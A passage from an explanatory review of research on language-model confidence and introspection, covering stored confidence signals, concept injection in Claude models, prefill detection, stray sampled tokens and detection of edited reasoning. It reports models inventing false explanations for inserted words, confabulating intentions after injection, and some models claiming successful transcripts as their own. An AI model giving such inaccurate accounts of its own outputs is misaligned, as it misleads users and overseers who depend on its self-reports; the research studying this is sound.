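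The newline also contained a little information about which errors Gemma could fix. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma later changed, the classifier predicted with an AUROC of 0.61 whether the new answer would be correct. Stated confidence, log-probability and the strength of the verdict combined did no better than chance.

A system relying on log-probabilities alone could conclude that its answer is probably wrong if even the most probable answer had a probability of only 0.3. Kumaran and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that such a system could never detect its own errors because the answer it chose is by definition the one it finds most probable. The better evidence for a separate evaluation is that log-probability was nearly useless for predicting which errors Gemma caught.

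### Deciding whether to answer

In a third study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first with four options and then with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69%, up from 64% when it had to answer every question.

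In all four models, token confidence and stated confidence from the first round each helped predict abstention, even after controlling for the other. The two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence helped predict abstention even though it was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a separate paper by Kumaran, found a similar pattern.

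To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma at the last token before its choice. Without steering, it abstained on 28% of questions. Strong steering towards low confidence raised the abstention rate to 66.5%, and strong steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

The size of this effect is less surprising given how the steering vector was built. It came from contrasting trials where the best answer was far more probable than abstaining with trials where the two were close. The model then chose whichever option was most probable. Steering therefore moved probability directly between answering and abstaining, at the position that produced the choice. The effect shows that this internal direction controls the decision, but the direction may represent little more than the decision.

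The vector before the answer explained 58% of the variation in token confidence and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. This seems to conflict with the finding that interventions before an answer don't affect stated confidence, but the tasks differ. A multiple-choice prompt already contains the options, so the model can assess them before choosing, whereas an open trivia question gives it no answer to assess until it has written one.

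The models could also follow an explicit rule about confidence, though imperfectly. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a stated threshold. At a threshold of 46%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its calibrated token confidence was 80%. If it had applied the rule exactly to that confidence, it would always have answered.

Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tests what models do instead of asking them to describe themselves, an approach borrowed from animal research. In one game, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate. Ackerman found that models released since early 2024 make some use of their own confidence, but only coarsely and depending on context. Tests like this avoid the problem of models imitating how people talk about confidence, but a model could still decide when to pass by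 recognizing hard questions, without using any information about its own probabilities.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Stated confidence is often wrong, even if it comes from an internal evaluation. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar looked for the reason in the geometry of the network's vectors, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

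They first asked each model to solve problems without mentioning confidence, and measured how often it was right over 50 attempts. A linear predictor could estimate this success rate from the vector at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The correlation was 0.80 in one Qwen model. They then asked each model how confident it was that it could solve each problem, without solving it, and trained a second predictor on those ratings.

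The two predictors used almost unrelated directions in the network. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. With ten directions for each quantity instead of one, the average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, close to the 79 degrees expected for random sets.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have information about their accuracy but don't use it when they state their confidence. The geometry alone can't establish this. A vector can have large components in two perpendicular directions, so the two quantities could still rise and fall together.

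Their steering experiments are stronger evidence. Moving the vectors along the confidence direction changed Llama's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 18% to 86%. They then used the accuracy predictor to choose how much to steer on each question. This reduced the calibration error of stated confidence from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. The networks evidently contained enough information for much better confidence statements, but an external program, rather than the models themselves, read that information and corrected the statements.

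Miao and Ungar also report a "reasoning contamination effect". They measured the directions differently here, by contrasting high and low values of each quantity. When a model only had to rate its confidence, the cosine similarity between the two directions reached +0.26. When it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so the directions partly opposed each other. The name is somewhat misleading, because the combined prompt asked for the rating first and the vectors came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem must have been enough to change the relationship.

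Miao and Ungar asked models to predict their success on a problem, which is a different kind of confidence from the one stored at Gemma's newline. Kumaran's teams asked them to judge a particular answer. In both cases, the stated number had an identifiable internal cause that was not simply the most accurate information available.

### What an outsider could read from the text

Finding that a stated confidence has an internal cause doesn't by itself show that the model has privileged access to its internal states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh and colleagues argue that several apparent successes at introspection depend on features of the text that anyone could read. They re-examined an experiment in which researchers divided sentences into two groups according to a model's internal vectors, showed the model labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The researchers took success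 to show that the model could monitor its own vectors.

Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings, the fixed vectors that stand for each token before the network processes it. These classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. When they based the labels on a direction unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label. The labels came from internal vectors, but the model didn't need to inspect those vectors to predict the labels.

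They also re-examined tests that ask a model whether someone has altered its internal vectors. They added trials in which the vectors were unaltered but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often classified these as internal alterations. When the researchers offered manipulation of the prompt as a separate option, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two apart. The models may have noticed that something was odd without detecting a change in their vectors.

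Singh and colleagues did not test stated confidence, but the first part of their critique applies to much of the evidence about it. The newline vector is computed from the question and answer in the prompt, so a capable reader of the same text might judge the answer just as well. In the error-detection study, a classifier that used only word frequencies and text lengths predicted Gemma's verdicts with an AUROC of 0.56, far below the newline vector's 0.99. That rules out very shallow cues, but such a classifier is a poor substitute for a reader who knows some trivia. A fairer comparison would use another language model of similar ability.

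Another part of that study suggests that Gemma was doing what such a reader would do. Kumaran and colleagues had it judge wrong answers written by GPT-4o, which the prompt attributed to "the candidate". Gemma approved 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions. A classifier trained on Gemma's judgements of its own answers also worked on its judgements of GPT-4o's. The stored assessment therefore doesn't depend on Gemma having written the answer, or on a memory of writing it.

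The critique applies less to the swap experiment, because the text stayed the same while the rating changed with the transplanted vector. An outsider with only the text could not have predicted that change, so stated confidence does depend on an internal state. By contrast, the trained reports that Tang, Kim and colleagues studied often did not change when a value was replaced.

But Singh and colleagues point out that showing a vector affects behaviour does not show that the model has introspective access to it. A model can classify a review's sentiment without observing its own vectors, and Gemma may similarly use its stored assessment to judge whether an answer is true without representing that assessment as its own state.

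The two groups also use "second-order" in different senses. For Kumaran's teams, confidence is second-order if it draws on information partly separate from the signal that produced the answer. Singh and colleagues call a representation second-order only if it is about another of the model's representations. An evaluation of whether "Ouagadougou" answers the question can meet the first definition but not the second, because it is about Burkina Faso's capital and not about the model. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the process counts as introspection in a stronger sense.

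## Whether a model remembers what it was about to say

Suppose an experimenter shows a model the sentence "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" and asks what word comes to mind. The experimenter prefills the reply with the word "bread", then asks the model whether it meant to say that or said it by accident. Models typically answer, correctly, that it was an accident.

To get this right, a model has to judge how likely it was to say "bread". It could reread the sentence and work out from scratch what it would have said, or it could consult states that the network computed before "bread" appeared, when it was predicting the first word of the reply. Only the second method would be a kind of memory of what the model was about to say. The stored confidence that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma doesn't show which method a model uses, because it was an assessment of an answer that the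 model had already read.

### Why rereading and remembering usually agree

On ordinary text, a stored prediction is the same one that a full recomputation would reach, because the tokens and weights determine everything in the key-value cache. A model that rereads the text and recomputes its prediction while writing a reply may be less accurate than it was the first time. But a wrong answer could also come from misreading the stored states, so errors don't show which method the model used.

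The distinction between rereading and remembering is also less sharp than it sounds. Later positions read the earlier text only through cached keys and values. Rereading therefore means using the parts of the cache that encode which words appeared and what they mean, while remembering means using the parts that encode what the model was about to say. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic describes a spectrum between the two, because a model can attend to any state between the raw input and the late layers.

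An experimenter can try to test whether a model remembers what it was about to say or only infers it from the text. The test is to change the model's stored states while keeping the tokens the same. If the model's answer changes, it wasn't relying only on the words in the text. However, it is hard to change what the model was about to say without also changing how it interprets the prompt.

### The "bread" experiment

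Lindsey ran this test on nine Claude models, from the Claude 3 generation to Opus 4.1, and on versions trained to avoid refusals. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's internal state just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average state for 100 other words. Lindsey then added this vector to the model's states at the tokens of the test sentence, which come before the prefilled word. This method is called *concept injection*.

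Without the injection, Opus 4.1 denied that it had meant to say "bread", but with the injection it often claimed that it had and made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind. In one published example, it then called its own explanation bizarre and backed away from it.

Lindsey used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each reply claimed or disowned the word. There were three controls:

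- Injecting the vector for an unrelated word did not make the model accept the prefilled word as readily. A general disturbance of the network therefore can't explain the effect.
- Injecting the matching vector after the prefilled word, at the tokens of the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect either. It isn't enough for the model to have bread "in mind" when it answers.
- Lindsey also measured how often the model could repeat the sentence word for word during an injection, to check that the vector hadn't overwritten the text.

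Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest drop in disowned words, and many of the other models showed a smaller one. In Opus 4.1, the effect was limited to a range of layers and peaked slightly past the middle of the network. Injection at a layer about two thirds of the way through worked best in two of Lindsey's other tests but had no effect here. This difference suggests that different kinds of self-report use different mechanisms.

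Lindsey concludes that the model checks the word against its earlier intentions. But the injection covered the sentence's tokens as well as the later position where the network predicts the first word of the reply. It may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, in which case a model that reread the sentence would find "bread" a reasonable response. The model's ability to repeat the sentence doesn't rule this out, because copying requires the identity of each word, not the meaning of the whole sentence.

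The injection probably also changed the prediction. In a companion test with the same question and no prefill, all the models named a word related to the injected concept much more often than chance. So "bread" may have been a likely reply with the bread vector in place. The model would say it meant "bread" whether it was rereading the altered states or remembering the altered prediction.

The blogger kindgracekind objects that an injection might change the model's report without showing how it normally detects prefills, and proposes tests that don't alter the model's internal states. One test adds a prefix, such as a few spaces, to a finished text and checks whether detection gets worse. However, the software would compute the cache for the new text from scratch, so the stored predictions would still match the reread text, and a drop in detection could come from either. In another test,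 two models judge each other's text, but kindgracekind notes that a model might do better on its own text simply because the style is familiar.

It is also unclear how far the Claude results apply to other models. In another test, Lindsey told the model that a "thought" might have been injected and asked whether it detected one. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best setting. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports no successes in 400 trials on that open model. The author tried only two concepts and ran the model at reduced numerical precision, and the test did not involve prefills.

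### Lower entropy on a model's own text

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of self-recognition in the next-token distribution itself, mostly using Llama 3.1 70B. The median entropy of the post-trained version's next-token distribution was 0.02 when it read its own chat replies and 1.74 when it read ordinary web text without chat formatting. A choice among six equally likely tokens has an entropy of about 1.74, while a choice between two tokens has an entropy of about 0.02 if one of them has a probability of 0.997.

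Web text differs from chat replies in many ways, so a fairer comparison uses replies by different models to the same questions. G. and Lindsey collected answers to 20 questions from Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi models, then had each model read all of them. Every model's average entropy was lowest on its own answers. The difference was almost absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 at about 70 billion. The base version of Llama 70B did not have lower entropy on the post-trained version's answers than on other models' answers.

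In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the advantage first appeared after training on example replies, and only when the text was in the assistant's part of the conversation. After further training on preferences between replies, it appeared in other formats too. Neither stage requires a model to learn from its own output as it generates it, so the effect can arise without such training.

Lower entropy is a weak form of recognition, though. A model's own text consists mostly of words to which it assigned high probability, and such words may lead to contexts where the next word is also easy to predict. This could lower entropy even if no internal state represents the text as the model's own.

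### An internal signal of surprise

To see how one token affects the next prediction, G. and Lindsey took a fixed context with entropy H and appended a single token with surprisal S. They tried tokens from 20 ranks of the distribution, from the most probable downwards, and measured the new entropy H′ after each one. The relative change in entropy was approximately linear:

`(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β`

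Entropy is the average surprisal, so the fraction on the right measures how much more surprising the token was than the model should have expected. Suppose, using made-up values, that a is 0.2, β is zero and the entropy is 1. A token with a surprisal of 2 raises the entropy to 1.2, while a token with a surprisal of 1 leaves it unchanged.

The sensitivity a was similar in chat and on web text, and in the base and post-trained models. But β was close to zero on web text and strongly negative in chat. With a β of −0.3, the entropy in the example would fall from 1 to 0.7 after a token of average surprisal, and even the more surprising token would lower it to 0.9. Part of this difference may arise because the chat contexts ended where a reply was about to begin, and the first word of a reply often makes the next one much easier to predict.

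Because of the same relation, temperature affects the network's later predictions as well as the visible style of the text. When the base model wrote at a low temperature, its entropy fell as unsurprising tokens accumulated, and at a high temperature it rose. The setting still reaches the network only through the tokens.

G. and Lindsey then looked in the network's internal states for the surprisal of the latest token. When they grouped the states at layer 21 by surprisal and averaged each group, the averages formed an ordered curve. Steering the first half of the network towards the high-surprisal averages raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering towards the low-surprisal ones lowered it. The network therefore has an internal signal of how unexpected a token was and uses it in making the next prediction.

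Similar averages existed for entropy, but steering with them barely changed it. When the target entropy varied over a range of 0.93, the actual entropy moved by only 0.04 in chat and 0.06 on web text. A researcher can read the entropy from those states, but the network's next prediction hardly depends on them.

Attention reads earlier positions only within the same layer, so the surprise signal at layer 21 of the model's 80 can't contain anything from the later layers of an earlier position, where the prediction is finished. The signal must come from an early draft of the prediction or a new estimate based on the text. It could help a model notice an improbable word, but it isn't a memory of the final probability the network gave that word.

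### Topics settled before the first word

For their next experiments, G. and Lindsey wrote eight pairs of prompts. Each pair had an open prompt, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and a specific one of the same length, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting".

G. and Lindsey sampled 50 replies to each open prompt at a temperature of 1. In every domain, the post-trained model's replies covered fewer topics than the base model's, and its most common topic appeared more often. They describe this as commitment to a topic before the first token. The result shows that the prompt alone largely determines the topic, but it doesn't show whether the network stored a topic as a plan, because the distribution of topics would look equally narrow either way.

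A prefill can start the reply on a topic other than the one the model favours. When the reply to the open prompt began with "Haggis is", the post-trained model's average entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than when the same words followed the request to describe haggis. This happened in all eight domains. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the prefill narrowed what had been a wide range of possible replies.

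### Swapping the prompt's stored states

G. and Lindsey used the same pairs of prompts to test explicit reports. They told Llama there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply. Llama had to answer the question, analyse its answer for signs of a prefill, and end with PREFILLED or NOT PREFILLED.

In both kinds of trial, they then replaced the open prompt's cached keys and values with those of the specific prompt in the pair. They could do this after the model had finished its answer but before it analysed it, so the answer's own cached states stayed the same.

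| Reply to the open prompt | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own free choice of topic | Verdict: not prefilled | Verdict: prefilled, in all 8 domains |
| Prefilled with the specific topic | Probability of "prefilled": 0.56 to 0.99 | Below 0.01 in 4 domains, 0.16 in the fifth |

The figure of eight out of eight is somewhat generous, because it counts a domain if the swap worked from any of several starting points. Swapping from the first token of the reply worked in five of the eight. The second row covers the five domains in which short prefills reliably led to detection: food, sport, chemical elements, art forms and technology. The residual probability of 0.16 was in the elements domain.

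G. and Lindsey also tested whether the verdict depended on the surprise signal. At each layer, they calculated how the swap changed the attention output, then split this change into a component along the surprisal and entropy directions and a component orthogonal to them. Adding only the orthogonal component had the full effect of the swap on the verdict, while adding only the other component did not change it.

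They conclude that a separate mechanism produces the verdict by comparing the reply with an intention stored at the user's tokens, and that it does this only when the model is about to report. The test shows that the information behind the new verdict doesn't arrive as a surprise signal, but it doesn't rule out a later step that uses one. The swapped states could deliver the topic "haggis", and the network could then compute how surprising the reply was given that topic.

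### Whether the swap changes a memory or the question

The stored states of the user's message hold the question as well as any plan for answering it. Later positions can read the message only through those states, so replacing all of them in effect replaces the message. If the reply was prefilled, the conversation after the swap is in effect a request to describe haggis followed by "Haggis is", which isn't suspicious. If the model chose its own topic and wrote about pizza, the conversation is now a request to describe haggis followed by a paragraph about pizza, and anyone reading it might suspect tampering.

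Simple rereading would therefore produce every verdict in the table. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on how well the reply fits the stored prompt, but it does not show that the network saved a prediction and looked it up.

If anything, the late swaps favour the rereading explanation. The network predicts the first word of a reply at a marker after the user's message. G. and Lindsey describe replacing only the cache entries for the user's tokens, so the marker's entries, computed from the original prompt, would have stayed in place. The verdict changed even though those entries are the most direct trace of what the model was about to say.

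The model's explanations are not a good guide to what causes its verdicts. In one published transcript, the model's output correctly identifies the reply as prefilled and describes the first sentence as more poetic than the model's usual tone. But in other trials, swapping the prompt's states removed the verdict without changing the reply's wording, so style alone can't have produced it.

Newer models also seem to rely on clues visible in the text, which they can use without remembering an earlier prediction. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into replies to questions such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged some of the insertions that went against its usual preference and none of the unaltered replies. Whether a model called the text foreign depended mainly on a mismatch in style.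 In longer transcripts of software tasks, some models were more likely to claim the work as their own if it had succeeded, and hidden formatting tags also affected the judgments.

A first step towards settling this would be to make the same swap in the text. The experimenter would replace the open prompt in the transcript with the specific one, then ask both the same model and a different one for a verdict. If their verdicts matched those given after the cache swap, there would be no reason to think the cache swap had changed anything other than the prompt.

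A more direct test would leave the prompt's states alone and change only the state at the position that predicted the disputed word. Kumaran and colleagues did something similar for confidence, and found that interfering just before the answer had no effect on Gemma's rating. The test would work best with words that fit the prompt equally well. Suppose a model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.95 and "couch" 0.01, and an experimenter prefills "couch". Most readers would see nothing wrong with the word, so if the model denied having intended it, the model would be using information about its own preferences, though it could still have recomputed them. The experimenter could then replace the state at the preceding position with one from a sentence in which the model gave "couch" a high probability. If the model now said it had intended "couch", even though the prompt's states were unchanged,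 its answer would depend on the stored prediction.

The transplant would have to leave the model's understanding of the sentence intact, which the experimenter could check by asking the model other questions about the sentence. Even then, a positive result would show only that the model kept some trace of its preferred word. To report a probability, the model would also need to distinguish a word it gave a probability of 0.3 from one it gave 0.01.

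### Detection that doesn't reach the answer

A model can deny in writing that it has information it still holds. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The text was the same with or without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from the cache.

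With no further explanation, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, so the sampled answer would nearly always be "no" in both cases. The difference was much clearer with the logit lens, a method that converts the states of intermediate layers into next-token probabilities. Around layers 58 to 62 of 64, the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

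Adding a document about how a model could access its earlier states raised the final probability of "yes" to 39.9% when there was an injection, but to only 0.8% when there was none. Such documents affect models differently. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

A model may become more likely to answer "yes" after an injection without having detected it. *Introspection or entropy?* found that, in 14 open-weight models, injections also shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" on unrelated questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. On average, the shift was no larger for questions about injected thoughts than for unrelated ones. Injections tended to weaken whichever answer the model had strongly favoured.

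Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used factual control questions, and the probability of "yes" hardly changed on those with clear answers. But a large shift in the logits can barely change a probability that starts close to 0% or 100%. A rise from 0.8% to 39.9% takes a shift of about 4.4 in the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no". The same shift would raise a probability of 0.001% to only about 0.08%.

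A general weakening of "no" can't explain another result from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. When they gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts, its probabilities carried up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which one they had injected. So information about the concept persisted in the cache and affected later predictions. They acknowledge that the concept could simply have remained active, without the model recognising that anyone had put it there. The injection also added content to the cache that the text did not determine, which never happens in normal use.

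### Feeding the distribution back

In ordinary generation, a model loses the next-token distribution after each draw because the loop is designed to feed back only the embedding of the drawn token. Some designs from 2025 keep part of the distribution. *Soft Thinking* (2025) feeds back an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. As *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) explains, the model does this only while it reasons, then switches to ordinary tokens to write a readable answer.

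Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, keep the drawn token and mix in the distribution. Their method, Mixture of Inputs, gives token i this weight in the average:

`w_i = (h × p_i + (k + 1 − h) × y_i) / (k + 1)`

Here p_i is the probability of token i, and y_i is 1 for the drawn token and 0 for all others. The variable h is the entropy divided by its maximum value, and k is an adjustable setting. Undrawn tokens get more weight as h increases.

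In the three-token example from the explanation of sampling, A, B and C had probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so h is 0.76. If the sampler draws B and k is 1, the next input is 71% B, 25% A and 3% C. Real vocabularies are much larger, which makes h smaller. With the same three probabilities in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the input would be 97% B.

Mixture of Inputs matched or beat ordinary generation in all 16 combinations of model and task, with an average gain of 1.8 percentage points. Feeding back the distribution without the drawn token usually lowered accuracy, in one case by 22.9 points on a programming test. *Soft Thinking* reports consistent improvements from feeding back the distribution alone, but it uses this method only during reasoning.

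These experiments measured accuracy on tasks such as mathematics and programming, not self-reports. But the designs remove one obstacle to accurate self-reports. The blended input enters at the first layer, so every later layer can process it, and later positions can read it from the early layers of the cache. If the blend were calculated after the temperature was applied, it would also carry some information about the temperature. A model would still have to separate the blend into tokens and probabilities and put them into words. Neither method teaches a model to do this, because both run on existing models without further training.

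## Noticing and repairing improbable words in a model's own text

An experimenter deliberately put "bread" into Claude's reply, but ordinary sampling also produces odd words, since it occasionally draws a token that the network gave a very low probability.

### How often the sampler draws from the tail

Suppose that the least likely tokens have a combined probability of 0.1% at every step. A 1,000-token reply then has a 63% chance of containing at least one of them (1 − 0.999^1000), and 10,000 tokens of reasoning would contain about ten on average.

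If 250,000 tokens share the 0.1% equally, each has a probability of 4 in a billion. The sampler will quite often draw one of them, even though it will almost certainly never draw any particular one.

Truncation removes most of this risk. In this example, top-p at 0.95 deletes the whole 0.1% tail because the cutoff falls well before it. Even a rule that only reduced the tail from 0.1% to 0.001% would lower the chance of at least one stray token in 1,000 tokens from 63% to 1%. Lowering the temperature also helps. A token that is a million times less likely than the top one at T = 1 becomes a trillion times less likely at T = 0.5.

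An improbable token isn't always a mistake, so a rule that deleted every unlikely token would also delete some harmless or useful ones. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) examined the first token of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to school mathematics problems. The top-ranked token had an average probability of 0.653 and the twentieth had 0.000013, yet solutions were about equally likely to be right whichever of the top 20 tokens they started with. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) gives "Wait" as an example of an improbable word that usefully redirects a line of reasoning.

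### Stray characters in ZAYA1's reasoning

*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes brief bursts of apparently random tokens in the reasoning of ZAYA1, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Zyphra. In seven published examples, the model was working through bracketed expressions when the sampler drew an unrelated token. Three of these tokens were Chinese characters, one was Ethiopic, one came from a script for Indigenous Canadian languages, and two were unused placeholders reserved in the vocabulary. The reasoning then mostly continued without an obvious reaction. None of the continuations mentions the stray token, though four start with a question mark, which might be a faint reaction.

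To find such cases, Washbourne and colleagues flagged tokens that had a high ID number, a rough sign of rarity, and a log-probability at least 2 below what a uniform distribution would give. With ZAYA1's vocabulary of 262,272 tokens, that log-probability cutoff corresponds to a probability of about 5 in 10 million. Entropy rose sharply around the flagged tokens, but the three most probable tokens still had a median combined probability of 0.7. The most probable token was a sensible continuation, most often "the".

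Washbourne and colleagues conclude that each stray token was just one of very many unlikely options. This is possible because the probabilities of many unlikely tokens can add up. If every token in the vocabulary had a probability exactly at the flagging limit, the total would be 13.5%.

A stray token can do harm even when the model recovers from it. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) explains that standard reinforcement learning rewards every token in a reply when the final answer is correct. A stray token in a successful solution therefore becomes more likely in future.

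The proposed remedy is min-p truncation, set to exclude any token less than one hundred-thousandth as probable as the top token. In the worst-affected version of the model that Zyphra had available, this cut the share of flagged responses from 19.9% to 0.1%. The rule excludes every flagged token as long as the top token has a probability above about 0.05. Top-p would be less reliable. If three tokens have a combined probability of 0.7, top-p at 0.95 keeps adding tokens until it has covered another 0.25, which could include many very improbable ones if the rest of the distribution is flat.

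For training, Washbourne and colleagues also recommend recording which tokens min-p removed at each step, so that the training software rescales the probabilities the same way the sampler did.

### Swapping a word while the model writes

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, tested how models react to odd words in their own replies. While a model answered a simple factual question, such as the capital of Australia, a program replaced each "the" with an unrelated word as soon as the model wrote it, and the model continued from the altered text. Cetoli used 100 questions and 101 replacements, which were 100 names of everyday objects, such as "scarf" and "canoe", and the phrase "Mandela effect", a name for false memories that many people share. Each of 19 open-weight models, with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters, completed 10,100 trials.

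Three language models judged by majority vote whether each reply remarked on the odd word, became incoherent or fixated on it ("derailed"), still gave the correct answer, or stated that one word had replaced another. A reply could receive several labels. The program also compared the average surprisal of the eight tokens after each inserted word with the average for the model's normal answer to the same question. The table shows nine of the 19 models.

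| Model | Remarked on the word | Derailed | Correct answer | Rise in surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46% | 76% | 48% | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45% | 83% | 38% | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 82% | 32% | 0.38 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13% | 97% | 12% | 0.54 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9% | 66% | 47% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 5% | 85% | 17% | 0.23 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3% | 82% | 28% | 0.40 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 1% | 79% | 36% | 0.06 |
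| Phi-4 (14B) | 1% | 62% | 48% | 0.30 |

Across all 19 models, 1% to 46% of replies commented on the word, and 62% to 97% derailed. Surprisal rose in every model, but the models with the largest rises weren't the ones that commented most. Model family predicted comments better than size or reasoning ability, neither of which predicted them well. The newer Qwen models commented less than Qwen2.5.

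Fewer than 0.1% of replies were labeled as stating that one word had replaced another, and even this figure may be too high. One of the labeled replies said that "hammock" in a list of days should be replaced with "Sunday", which proposes a substitution rather than reporting one. Another said the substitution was in the user's question.

When a model did comment on the word, it usually gave an innocent and false explanation. Gemma 3 27B wrote of its "scarf", "I was trying to be playful". Qwen2.5-72B apologised for "Rowboat" and wrote that it had meant to write "That's all!" Qwen2.5-14B attributed "doormat" to a typo by the user. Some replies corrected the word without explaining it, as when Gemma 4 31B wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra. Wait, I mean Canberra."

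The phrase "Mandela effect", a possible hint, raised the share of replies that commented from 16% to 22%, but it raised derailment more, from 78% to 89%. Its effect on comments differed greatly between models, with the share rising from 46% to 78% in Qwen2.5-14B and falling from 45% to 10% in Qwen2.5-72B.

### What the swaps can show

Cetoli interprets the rise in surprisal as evidence that every model registers the swap internally. That is plausible, since G. and Lindsey found an internal surprise signal that raises the entropy of the next prediction. But the comparison is biased towards a rise and might show one even without a swap. Each eight-token window starts where a noun would normally follow "the", and nouns are often hard to predict, while the baseline averages over the whole normal answer. The eight tokens after each "the" in the normal answer would be a fairer baseline.

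The surprisal figures also measure uncertainty about the continuation, not how odd the inserted word was. All the models used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so higher surprisal means that token was less probable than usual. The rises of 0.06 to 0.54 correspond to a drop of 6% to 42% in the geometric mean probability of the chosen tokens. A model can become less certain about how to continue without representing the reason for its uncertainty.

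Derailment is similarly hard to interpret because the program kept replacing words throughout the reply, even where the model tried to discuss the problem, although it left some quoted uses of "the" unchanged. A reply with "scarf" in six places reads as incoherent even if the model wrote everything else normally. A single swap would be closer to an ordinary sampling accident and would better show whether a model can recover from one.

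The false explanations are less serious failures than they appear. As with prefills, the network is in the same state whether a program inserted "rowboat" or the sampler drew it, and a slip is the more likely cause of a single odd word. Greedy decoding could never have produced "rowboat", but a model could use that fact only if it had information about the decoding setting. Repetition is stronger evidence of interference. If a sampler drew "cello" with a probability of one in a thousand each time, the probability of drawing it six times in a row would be 10^-18. The model that wrote "cello" six times therefore had good evidence of a systematic cause, but it gave the user's question as the explanation.

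The results have other limits. The models all fitted on one 48 GB graphics card, several of them at reduced numerical precision, and Cetoli used a standard prompt format that may not have switched on their reasoning modes. Replies stopped at 256 tokens. The three judges were also among the models tested, and no human checked a sample of their labels. Nobody asked the models whether anything was wrong, so the benchmark measures how often they comment unprompted, and they may be able to detect the swap much more often than that.

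### Altered reasoning

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked four large open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) whether their reasoning had been changed. They gave the models back their reasoning on questions from science, general knowledge and mathematics tests, after editing half of the texts. They warned the models that someone might have changed the reasoning, and asked for a verdict either after the reasoning was complete or while the model was continuing it.

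Accuracy was usually only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and the difference was often not statistically significant. In early tests without a warning, accuracy was at chance. When the experimenters deleted the second half of the reasoning, most models' accuracy on two of the three question sets was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The models did no better when the experimenters replaced all of the reasoning with another model's. They did best when the experimenters inserted one irrelevant step.

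In a further test, the models had to locate an edit after being told what kind it was. On general knowledge questions, they located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but a deleted or paraphrased step in less than 10%. This is consistent with the models noticing text that stands out, since an irrelevant step introduces improbable text, whereas a paraphrase may be about as probable as the original and a deletion leaves only a gap. When the inserted step was a non sequitur on a relevant topic, detection during reasoning fell well below chance.

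Napa and colleagues also gave each model edited and unedited reasoning by other models. The models detected edits about as accurately as in their own reasoning, and none of the differences was significant. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a general ability to spot abnormal reasoning. However, the comparison could have missed a small advantage on a model's own reasoning, because with 200 questions per condition, two accuracies near 50% have to differ by about 10 points to be significantly different. Models may also have information about which text is their own that they don't use when judging whether reasoning was edited, since G. and Lindsey found lower entropy on models' own replies.

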